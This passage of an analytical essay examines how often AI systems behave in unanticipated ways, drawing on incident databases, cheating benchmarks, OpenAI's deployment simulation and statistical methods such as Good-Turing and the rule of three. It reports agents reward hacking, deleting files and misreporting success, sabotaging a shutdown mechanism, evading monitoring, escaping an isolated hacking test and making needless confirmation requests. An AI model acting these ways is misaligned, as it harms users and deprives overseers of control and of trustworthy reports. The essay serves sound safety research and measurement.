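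### Other agents

AISI also found that one agent had left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts and other material it had left behind. AISI had meant to assess each agent independently.

Agents that can see one another's work could also pick up bad habits from it. In a hypothetical group of agents that rarely cheat alone, a cheating agent might have a 40% chance of converting each honest agent it works with. If each cheating agent works with three honest ones, it converts 1.2 on average, and cheating spreads. If it works with two, it converts 0.8 on average, and the spread eventually dies out.

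A developer who tested such agents one at a time would see very little cheating and might reasonably expect a large team of them to be honest. The whole system could therefore do something nobody anticipated, even if each part had been well tested.

### System failures and operator errors

Operators of an AI system can give it excessive permissions, keep no backups or connect a test to the wrong network. Blaming the model for these ordinary errors would leave them uncorrected. But an operator's error can make harm possible without explaining why the system acted harmfully. It helps to ask separately whether a proper setup would have prevented the harm and whether a different model would have behaved better in the same setup.

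For the AISI incident, the answer to both questions is probably yes. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' anti-hacking filters, and it acknowledged that its choices had partly enabled the behavior. Its monitoring was not designed to watch the runs in real time. Some of the instructions also mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the prohibited solution in 7 of the 10 runs with those instructions.

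The setup only partly explains why agents attacked real targets. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions, and the agents could not have reached anyone without internet access. But AISI found that agents sometimes acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. The choice of model also made a large difference, whatever the reason. In Anthropic's replays, newer models began the attack in 0 to 13% of cases, compared with 83% for Mythos 5 from early points.

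Operator error played a larger part in four other incidents that Anthropic disclosed. In cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner, the people running the exercise told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it online. Mythos 5, by contrast, had to come up with its own reasons for treating a real maintainer as simulated.

The causes are easier to distinguish in the Replit case. Separating the development and production databases would have prevented the loss, but it would not have made the agent follow the instruction to stop or tell the truth about the backup. The cause of Bing's behavior is still disputed because Microsoft's limit on conversation length reduced the problem but did not show whether length, the model's training or provocation by users mattered most.

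### Searching real conversations for unlisted failures

These failures came to light because a columnist published a transcript, a customer complained or a security alarm went off. A developer with millions of users can also search for failures, but a search for known kinds won't find new ones. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to find new kinds by starting with users' reactions.

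OpenAI used reasoning models to find problems in past ChatGPT conversations without having to specify the failures in advance. The models searched conversations from users whose settings allowed it for places where the user became more frustrated, upset or discouraged. They then assessed whether something ChatGPT had done might have caused the change, and the system grouped the problems by theme.

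Conversations where the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on something in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours. In another, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro and got one that deleted entire rows. A reviewer who saw only the code might have thought it was fine, but the problem became clear when the user reported losing all the data.

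OpenAI checked the judges by comparing their findings for several models. The findings matched differences OpenAI already knew about, such as GPT-5's less friendly tone compared with GPT-4o. More capable judges also agreed more closely with human experts about how serious a problem was. Sheahan suggests that detection will therefore improve as models do.

A doubled rate is a useful clue, but if the user's mood worsens in only a small share of conversations, most violations will still occur in the others. For example, if mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and these are exactly twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they would make up only 18% of the conversations with violations. A search limited to them would miss the other 82%.

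The method is also weakest when the user is content. Many people enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic update like GPT-4o's could leave their mood unchanged or improve it. A user who believes the model searched the web, when it only did a sum in the browser, has no reason to get annoyed. Sheahan reports that the judges found some problems that users apparently had not noticed, but only in conversations already selected because the user's mood had worsened. When an agent works alone overnight, there may be no user reactions for a judge to read.

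Most of the published examples, such as overconfidence and false claims of progress, are also new instances of kinds of failure that developers already knew about. They show that the judges can find failures without a list of what to look for, which helps catch instances that no test covered. They are weaker evidence that the method would recognize a kind of failure nobody had thought of, particularly one that users liked.

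## How often unanticipated behavior occurs

OpenAI's judges found failures in past conversations that no test had covered, but a list of failures doesn't show how common they are. "How often does this happen?" can mean three different things, and each needs its own numerator and denominator:

| Question | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a known misbehavior occur? | Runs or conversations in which a grader finds it | All the runs or conversations the grader checked |
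| How often does a release bring a new kind of behavior? | Releases in which auditors find at least one new kind | All the releases that auditors searched equally hard |
| How often is a surprise severe? | Surprises that pass a stated threshold of harm | All surprises, including the harmless ones |

How often a model misbehaves can be a poor guide to how often new kinds of behavior appear. For example, a model that cheats in half its test runs may do so only in well-known ways, and a release can introduce a new kind of behavior that occurs once in a million conversations and hurts nobody.

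Researchers have measured the first rate many times but have very little data on the second. Williams and colleagues know of one significant new misalignment across four GPT-5-series releases, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%. Nobody has a good denominator for the third rate, because people rarely write down harmless surprises.

### What incident databases count

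The AI Incident Database seems the obvious place to look for a base rate. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incidents in the database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. Globaia, a website that cites the Stanford AI Index 2026, reports fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025.

Incidents per use may still have fallen. For example, if AI use grew tenfold while yearly incidents grew 3.6-fold, incidents per use fell by 64%. Nobody has a count of total use across all companies' products, so the database can't show whether the rate rose or fell.

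The database's entries also depend on what its editors choose to look for. According to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), it added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, numbered 1471 to 1618. At least 15 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and worked backward through the local press. Other entries describe events from as early as 2020. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

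Most of the entries aren't about unanticipated behavior. The two largest groups among the 148 were scams and impersonation (27 incidents) and political influence operations (25), and in most of these the AI did what someone wanted. In September 2026 the database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, featured Incident 1697, about a police officer who used a license-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. MIT's overview of reported incidents classifies about half as intentionally caused.

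Atherton put 11 of the 148 in a group for agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and several of those are also deliberate, such as a ransomware attack. Incident 1542 is closer to unintended behavior, because an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, although she had told it to stop.

The databases also omit many unanticipated behaviors. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor documents "the negative outcomes of AI", so it excludes AlphaGo's move 37 and MELVIN's ten-dimensional state. Only 2% of the incidents in MIT's overview happened before deployment, whereas most of the reward hacking researchers have described happened in training or testing.

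Even a database restricted to unanticipated behavior would overstate how severe such behavior is, because the press is more likely to report striking cases. Suppose 10,000 unanticipated behaviors occur in a year and 10 are severe. If journalists report half of the severe ones and 1.5% of the rest, they will publish 5 severe cases and about 150 others. Severe cases then make up about 3% of the reports, roughly 30 times their true share.

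Some serious cases also stay hidden for a long time. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents along with a new framework for reporting misalignment (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). In October, it disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). A plot of these incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden rise caused at least partly by the new framework.

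### Collections of striking cases

Researchers' own collections also don't show how often unexpected behavior occurs. Dharna and colleagues write that their 26 anecdotes show it to be "commonplace in modern AI". The anecdotes show that it occurs in many kinds of system. But if researchers have carried out a million training runs, they could supply 26 anecdotes whether one run in ten surprised somebody or one in ten thousand.

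*Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova et al., 2025) describes a five-week contest in August and September 2025 in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, paid for examples of misalignment. Contributors submitted a prompt and a small computing environment. Palisade ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 in each environment, used a language model to check the logs for misalignment, and then chose the winners by hand. It received 295 submissions and gave nine of them awards of $250 to $1,000.

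The top prize went to a test in which the agent had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between stacks. The prompt prohibited programming, but the agent wrote a short program that generated all 255 moves. The game detected this, invalidated the puzzle and created a file recording the cheating. The agent then tried to delete the file.

Nine out of 295 is 3%, but that figure depends on the judges' standards and is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave. The first of Palisade's eight criteria was "viral potential". An entry also had to involve real harm or an ethical violation, pose a threat that non-experts could grasp, and fit into two or three sentences. Palisade told contributors to avoid well-known cases such as cheating at chess. These criteria disfavored harmless, technical, dull or already familiar behavior, which probably makes up most misbehavior.

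The rate of misbehavior also can't be calculated, because contributors could revise a prompt until the agent misbehaved, and nobody recorded how many versions they tried. Turtayev and colleagues say that eliciting misbehavior this way differs from finding it unprompted in the wild, and that they did not test variations of the prompts.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues made a broader criticism of research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. They compared it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Episodes such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water" and "bird" near a swan impressed researchers at the time. When Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs copied what a teacher had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues argued that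 scheming research similarly read human traits into its subjects, relied too heavily on anecdote, and lacked a clear theory of what it was testing.

A single verified case can show that a behavior is possible, but not how often it occurs. For example, one transcript could disprove a developer's claim that its model never tampers with a shutdown command.

Turtayev and colleagues cite a Palisade experiment in which o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. In one, agents got a new problem with no record of anyone else's work. Among agents that had earlier seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

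I think this answers the complaint about anecdotes fairly well where the experiments exist. The criticism still partly holds, because a carefully measured rate in an invented situation doesn't show how often that situation arises.

### Measured rates for known kinds

The widest current comparison of cheating is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which the agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

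OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1%. Rates ranged from 8.0% to 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models and from 16.6% to 44.1% for four models with downloadable weights.

Small differences in the ranking may mean nothing. Faisal reports that each variant ran only five times and that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 stretches from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average can also hide a concentrated problem. A model that cheats in 20% of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 has an average of 0.8%. (Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but says that it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.)

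Other tests give similarly wide ranges. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 on hacking challenges. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks.

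The measured rate of cheating depends heavily on who checks. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and audited every run. With ordinary prompts, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions. Kouremetis contrasts this with two earlier audits, in which the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from a hacking benchmark called Cybench, and a study called Meerkat found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a pass rate of nearly 100% on Cybench with no cheating audit.

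These three percentages have different denominators. Models passed 41.5% of Dreadnode's tasks, and 26.1% without cheating, so they passed by cheating in 15.4% of all runs. That is still about 50 times NIST's figure. Kouremetis calls the Dreadnode result the "ground truth". That seems too strong, because different models and tasks could account for some of the gap. But NIST had cautioned that its figures show what its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

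Instructions also affect how often models cheat. When Dreadnode listed prohibited behaviors in the prompt and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the measured tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But one of the anti-cheating prompts increased it for four of the models.

Few studies measure how often these behaviors occur in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organization Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. In one session, an agent failed to convert a test, deleted it, and then reported that it had converted the tests.

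| Source | What it counted | Setting | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Runs with cheating | 25 test scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8%, by model |
| Kouremetis | Passes obtained by cheating | 23 hacking tasks | 37.1% |
| The Decoder | Cheating by GPT-5.4 | Hacking challenges | 14.1% |
| Zhang | Sessions with severe misrepresentation of success | Real coding work | About 2% |
| Williams and colleagues | Turns in which GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to have finished or answered | Real ChatGPT use | 0.26% |
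| Williams and colleagues | Turns with calculator hacking by GPT-5.4 | Real ChatGPT use | 0.035% |

### Why tests and ordinary use differ so much

GPT-5.4's rate in the hacking challenges was about 50 times its rate of false claims in ChatGPT and 400 times its rate of calculator hacking. The ratios are rough because these are different behaviors, but one should expect a large gap.

Most of it probably comes from opportunity. A test of cheating gives the agent something to cheat on, and an ordinary conversation usually doesn't. The overall rate is a product:

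$$P(\text{cheats}) = P(\text{opportunity}) \times P(\text{cheats} \mid \text{opportunity})$$

If a model takes 14% of its opportunities to cheat but only one conversation in 500 offers one, it cheats in 0.028% of conversations. The same model would cheat in 14% of conversations in a test where every conversation offered one opportunity. Developers also often choose test cases because they are difficult. For example, OpenAI's system cards include tests made from real prompts that had previously led its models to misbehave, so the failure rate on them will be higher than in normal traffic.

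The rate also depends on the unit of measurement. Williams and colleagues graded one ChatGPT reply at a time, while a run on a hacking challenge may involve hundreds of actions. If each action has a 0.1% chance of being a cheat, a run of 200 actions has an 18% chance of containing at least one. This may partly explain why Zhang's rate for whole coding sessions lies between the two extremes.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In 26.8% of runs on one group of alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that its alignment was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. This could raise or lower the measured rate. A model might behave better because it expects a grader, or worse because it assumes the potential victims are part of the exercise, as Mythos 5 often did.

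A low rate in ordinary use can still mean a large number of cases. At a hypothetical billion turns a day, a rate of 0.26% would produce 2.6 million false claims. A developer deciding whether to give an agent access to a company's files also needs the rate measured in tests, because that job will offer many more opportunities for unanticipated behavior than a typical chat.

### Estimating the chance of something new

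None of these rates covers kinds of behavior that nobody has seen yet. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how likely the next animal in a survey is to belong to a species the survey has not yet recorded. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this during his wartime work on codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose that auditors examine $n$ conversations and sort them by the kind of behavior they contain, counting ordinary good behavior as one very common kind. Let $N_1$ be the number of kinds that appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is

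$$P(\text{next conversation shows an unseen kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

To see why, imagine removing one conversation from the sample. Its behavior would be new to someone who had seen all the others only if none of them showed the same kind of behavior. This is true of $N_1$ of the $n$ conversations.

The same argument works in algebra. If kind $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$, the expected number of kinds that appear exactly once is $\sum_i n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Dividing by $n$ gives

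$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

which is exactly the probability that a conversation is of a kind that did not appear in the $n-1$ conversations before it. For a large sample, one conversation more or less hardly changes the answer.

Suppose auditors check 1,000,000 conversations and find 12 kinds of misbehavior that appear only once each. The chance that the next conversation shows an unseen kind is then about 12 in a million, or 0.0012%. A service with a billion conversations a day would have about 12,000 such conversations daily. These could all come from just 24 unseen kinds that each occur once in two million conversations.

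The estimate is rough. If another five kinds appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation for the error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{N_1+2N_2}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{12+10}}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 4.7 \text{ per million}$$

where $N_2$ is the number of kinds seen twice. The 95% range is therefore about 3 to 21 per million, or 3,000 to 21,000 conversations a day. (If no kind appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, which is too confident, because a clean sample can only put an upper limit on the rate.)

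The estimate assumes that the auditors recognize strange behavior when they see it. If they overlook half of the kinds that appear once, the estimate will be about half what it should be. The estimate also depends on what they count as a separate kind. If they decide that nine of the 12 are examples of reward hacking, which they have seen many times, it drops from 12 to 3 per million.

The conversations also have to be independent, and conversations of agents that work together aren't. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Suppose there are 100 teams of 100 agents, and three of the teams each invent a different trick, which 40 teammates copy. An auditor who counts the 10,000 agents separately finds no trick that occurs only once, and so estimates the chance of a new one at zero. If the auditor counts by team instead,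 each of the three tricks occurs once, and the estimated chance that the next team will invent another is 3%.

The most restrictive assumption is that the next conversation comes from the same source as the sample. This is false when a new model is released. A million conversations with earlier models would not have revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking. It is also false when people use the same model in new ways. Williams and colleagues list new applications, third-party tools, world events and seasonal changes that can make past conversations unrepresentative. They also found that the rates of known misbehaviors often varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation.

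The Good-Turing estimate is therefore most useful for a product that is already running and not changing much. It is least reliable just after a major release, when developers most want it.

### What the record looks like

Even without a base rate, the recorded cases can show what tends to go wrong, how bad it was and who noticed, though what they show depends on who kept the record.

In researchers' collections, the most persistent mechanisms are flawed objectives and gaps in the environment. They account for the falling creatures of 1994 and the boat of 2016, and coding agents still exploit both. Users report something else. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts and has a language model label them. Despite the project's name, only 6.0% of the reports carry the label for reward hacking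 and 1.2% the one for tampering with tests. Overeagerness accounts for 43.4%, and destructive actions for 17.2%. (A report can have several labels.)

The difference may lie mostly in what each group can see. Researchers watch the score and notice when it rises for the wrong reason, while users, who never see a score, notice when an agent rewrites a file it had no reason to change.

Most of the reported harm was small. The labeling model rated 40.7% of the complaints as negligible and 38.1% as minor, meaning that the user could recover what was lost. It rated 17.1% as significant and 3.4%, or 121 reports, as severe. Nobody has verified the reports. Users also have more reason to post about serious losses, such as a deleted database, so the true share of severe cases is probably lower. The project has no figure for how many sessions went well.

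Developers have often not been the first to notice unanticipated behavior. Users posted the new Bing's insults, and Jason Lemkin reported that his database had been deleted. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test in July 2026, Hugging Face made the attack public five days before OpenAI acknowledged its role, according to Faisal. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. The goblins are an exception, since OpenAI's own staff found them.

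Outside testers find many of the rest. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 18 cases from the organization's own capability evaluations. In 25 of the listed incidents, the agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. However, an agent that erased the evidence would have been much less likely to end up on the list.

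## What testing before release can show

A developer may test a model for some behavior thousands of times before release without seeing it once. From that result, the developer can easily calculate a likely upper limit on how often the behavior happens, but can't conclude that it never does.

### The arithmetic of a clean test

Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of failing in any one conversation, and that the conversations are independent. The chance of getting through $n$ of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

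$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above $3/n$, a clean test would have had less than a 5% chance, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is lower. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same limit for small medical trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, since their absence doesn't mean the drug can't cause them.

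If 100,000 test conversations produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3 in 100,000, which could still mean nearly 30,000 failures in a billion conversations. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million. A developer would need to test about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

The calculation assumes that the test conversations are independent and resemble real ones. Suppose a developer writes 100 scenarios and has a program reword each one 1,000 times. If failure depends on the scenario and not on the wording, the 100,000 conversations provide only as much evidence as 100 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.003%.

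### Older results on software

Safety engineers ran into this problem long before language models. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much testing it would take to show that a program met such a requirement. They imagined an observer who knows nothing about the program except that it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is

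$$P = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. Showing an even chance of lasting a billion hours would take a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for over a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

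Butler and Finelli also considered predicting reliability from the improvement engineers see as they fix bugs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would have needed 23 repairs to become reliable enough, and finding the last of those bugs would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones each cause failures very rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation.

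A developer can shorten these waiting times for a language model by running thousands of copies at once. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster and cheaper computers have made much more extensive testing feasible, but argue that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the "oracle" that decides if each output is correct can be trusted. For a language model, the oracle is the grader, which is often another language model. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed numerical limits on what testing can establish that others had attributed to them, because those limits depend on the system and the evidence available.

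Use has grown along with testing, though. If a service has a billion conversations a day and its developer wants fewer than one catastrophic failure a year, the failure rate has to be below 1 in 365 billion. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 1.1 trillion conversations without such a failure, or three years of the service's own traffic. The developer can accept a far higher rate of merely annoying failures, and ordinary testing is good enough for those.

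Other evidence could reduce the amount of testing needed, but Littlewood and Strigini found none that was strong enough. If an observer starts with no knowledge of a method and sees it succeed $n$ times out of $n$, the probability that it will succeed next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is only 86% after five successes. A proof that software meets its specification can help, but nobody has a formal specification of a good answer to whatever a user might ask.

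Repairing a program can introduce a new fault, so engineers have to test the repaired program at length before they can trust it as much as the old one. The same is true of a language model, probably to a greater degree, because retraining can also change behavior it was not meant to change.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 9,999 times and dangerous instructions once. An ordinary test records "no failure" whether a prompt nearly caused one or never could. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use this difference by measuring a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a given behavior. They can often calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the behavior to occur.

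Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. To forecast how high these will go in a larger set, the researchers convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. They then assume that among the highest scores, the share $S(\psi)$ of prompts that score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives $-(\log n + b)/a$ as the score that one prompt in $n$ will exceed.

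A hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts shows how the forecast works:

| One prompt in … | … has at least this chance of causing the behavior | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

The chances are 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻² and 10⁻¹, with the exponent halving at each step, which is what a straight line in ψ means. A developer who collected one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but among 100,000 prompts from users, one would probably produce the behavior about a tenth of the time.

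The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which gives an approximately straight line.

Researchers tested a forecasting method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 100 to 1,000 test prompts, they forecast the highest probability that any single prompt in another set of 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The second set was never more than 1,000 times larger than the first, and both always came from the same source.

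Later work has found weaknesses in both the sample size and the choice of prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. One reason the method can fail is that a line fitted to common kinds of prompt contains no information about a kind missing from the sample. In a game they built around this problem, the most dangerous prompts for extracting a password made up 0.32% of the total. A test of 44 prompts usually included none of them, but a later set of 891 usually included at least one.

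Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its risks easier to forecast. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password game, and a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety, another example of Goodhart's law.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives some indirect support for the straight line. Four models' toxicity scores had roughly the Gumbel shape once Zhou corrected for the scorer's upper limit. But the study also shows that small samples can mislead. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model seemed to change the shape substantially, but with 30,000 the apparent change shrank by a factor of 30. Jones and colleagues based their forecasts on at most 1,000 prompts.

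For many behaviors, nobody can directly calculate the probability that a prompt will elicit them, and estimating it by repetition takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five models 313 harmful requests, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts.

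Testers can estimate how often a model gives a rare harmful answer without sampling it many thousands of times. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common, then correct for the alteration. If the chance of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 10 in the altered one, about 50 of 500 answers from the altered model will be harmful. Each counts as a thousandth of an answer, because the original model is 1,000 times less likely to write it. The estimate is therefore 0.05 harmful answers in 500, or 1 in 10,000. Asking the original model 500 times would most likely have produced no harmful answers.

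Angell and colleagues report that with these estimates, extreme value forecasts accurately predicted the worst harm on new prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum found otherwise, so the accuracy of the forecast probably depends a lot on the prompts and the behavior. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording could change a prompt's probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. None of this work can forecast a new kind of harmful behavior, because researchers have to define a behavior before they can calculate its probability.

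### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method, which Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation, that can look for new kinds of behavior as well as count known ones. The researchers take a real ChatGPT conversation with an older model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Automated auditors search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed. Graders then count the known kinds, and the share of replies with each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is public, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

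The study tracked 20 categories of misbehavior in about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, and the main study left out business customers and the coding agent Codex.

OpenAI's system cards rely on "Challenging Prompts", a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover nine of the 20 categories, all of them types of disallowed content. In 13 cases across three releases, the real rate in one of those nine categories changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts involved extremist content. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the scores stayed at zero while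 the real rate rose and fell.

Predicting the size of a rate was harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behavior with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. But the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. They were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, though slightly worse on average by the scoring rule the team had chosen in advance.

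| Behavior (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple. It also predicted a steep fall in calculator hacking (passing off sums as web searches), but the rate more than tripled, so that forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

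Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between the two models, so predicting no change was hard to improve on. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than that prediction in 8. This is encouraging, but a developer deciding on a release doesn't know which rates are about to change.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but most of the largest errors appeared in this test too, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, and less from changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in how they generated the replies, which they say they have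 since fixed.

The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, then improved the simulation and registered the final ones on April 20, after the model's release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The original forecasts didn't significantly beat the assumption of no change either. Because the same graders produced both the forecasts and the results, the comparison can't reveal a misbehavior that the graders consistently overlook.

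Calculator hacking was also the only new kind of misalignment that the team knew of in this traffic, and it reports that an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have found it before release. The researchers already knew about it when they checked, and it was fairly common, so this is limited evidence that an audit would find something rarer. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and an audit of real conversations found none. At that rate, a new kind would appear about 20 times in their sample of 700,000. They assumed that the auditors would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. (The audit looked only for misalignment, so a harmless habit such as mentioning goblins would not have counted.)

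### What a simulation leaves out

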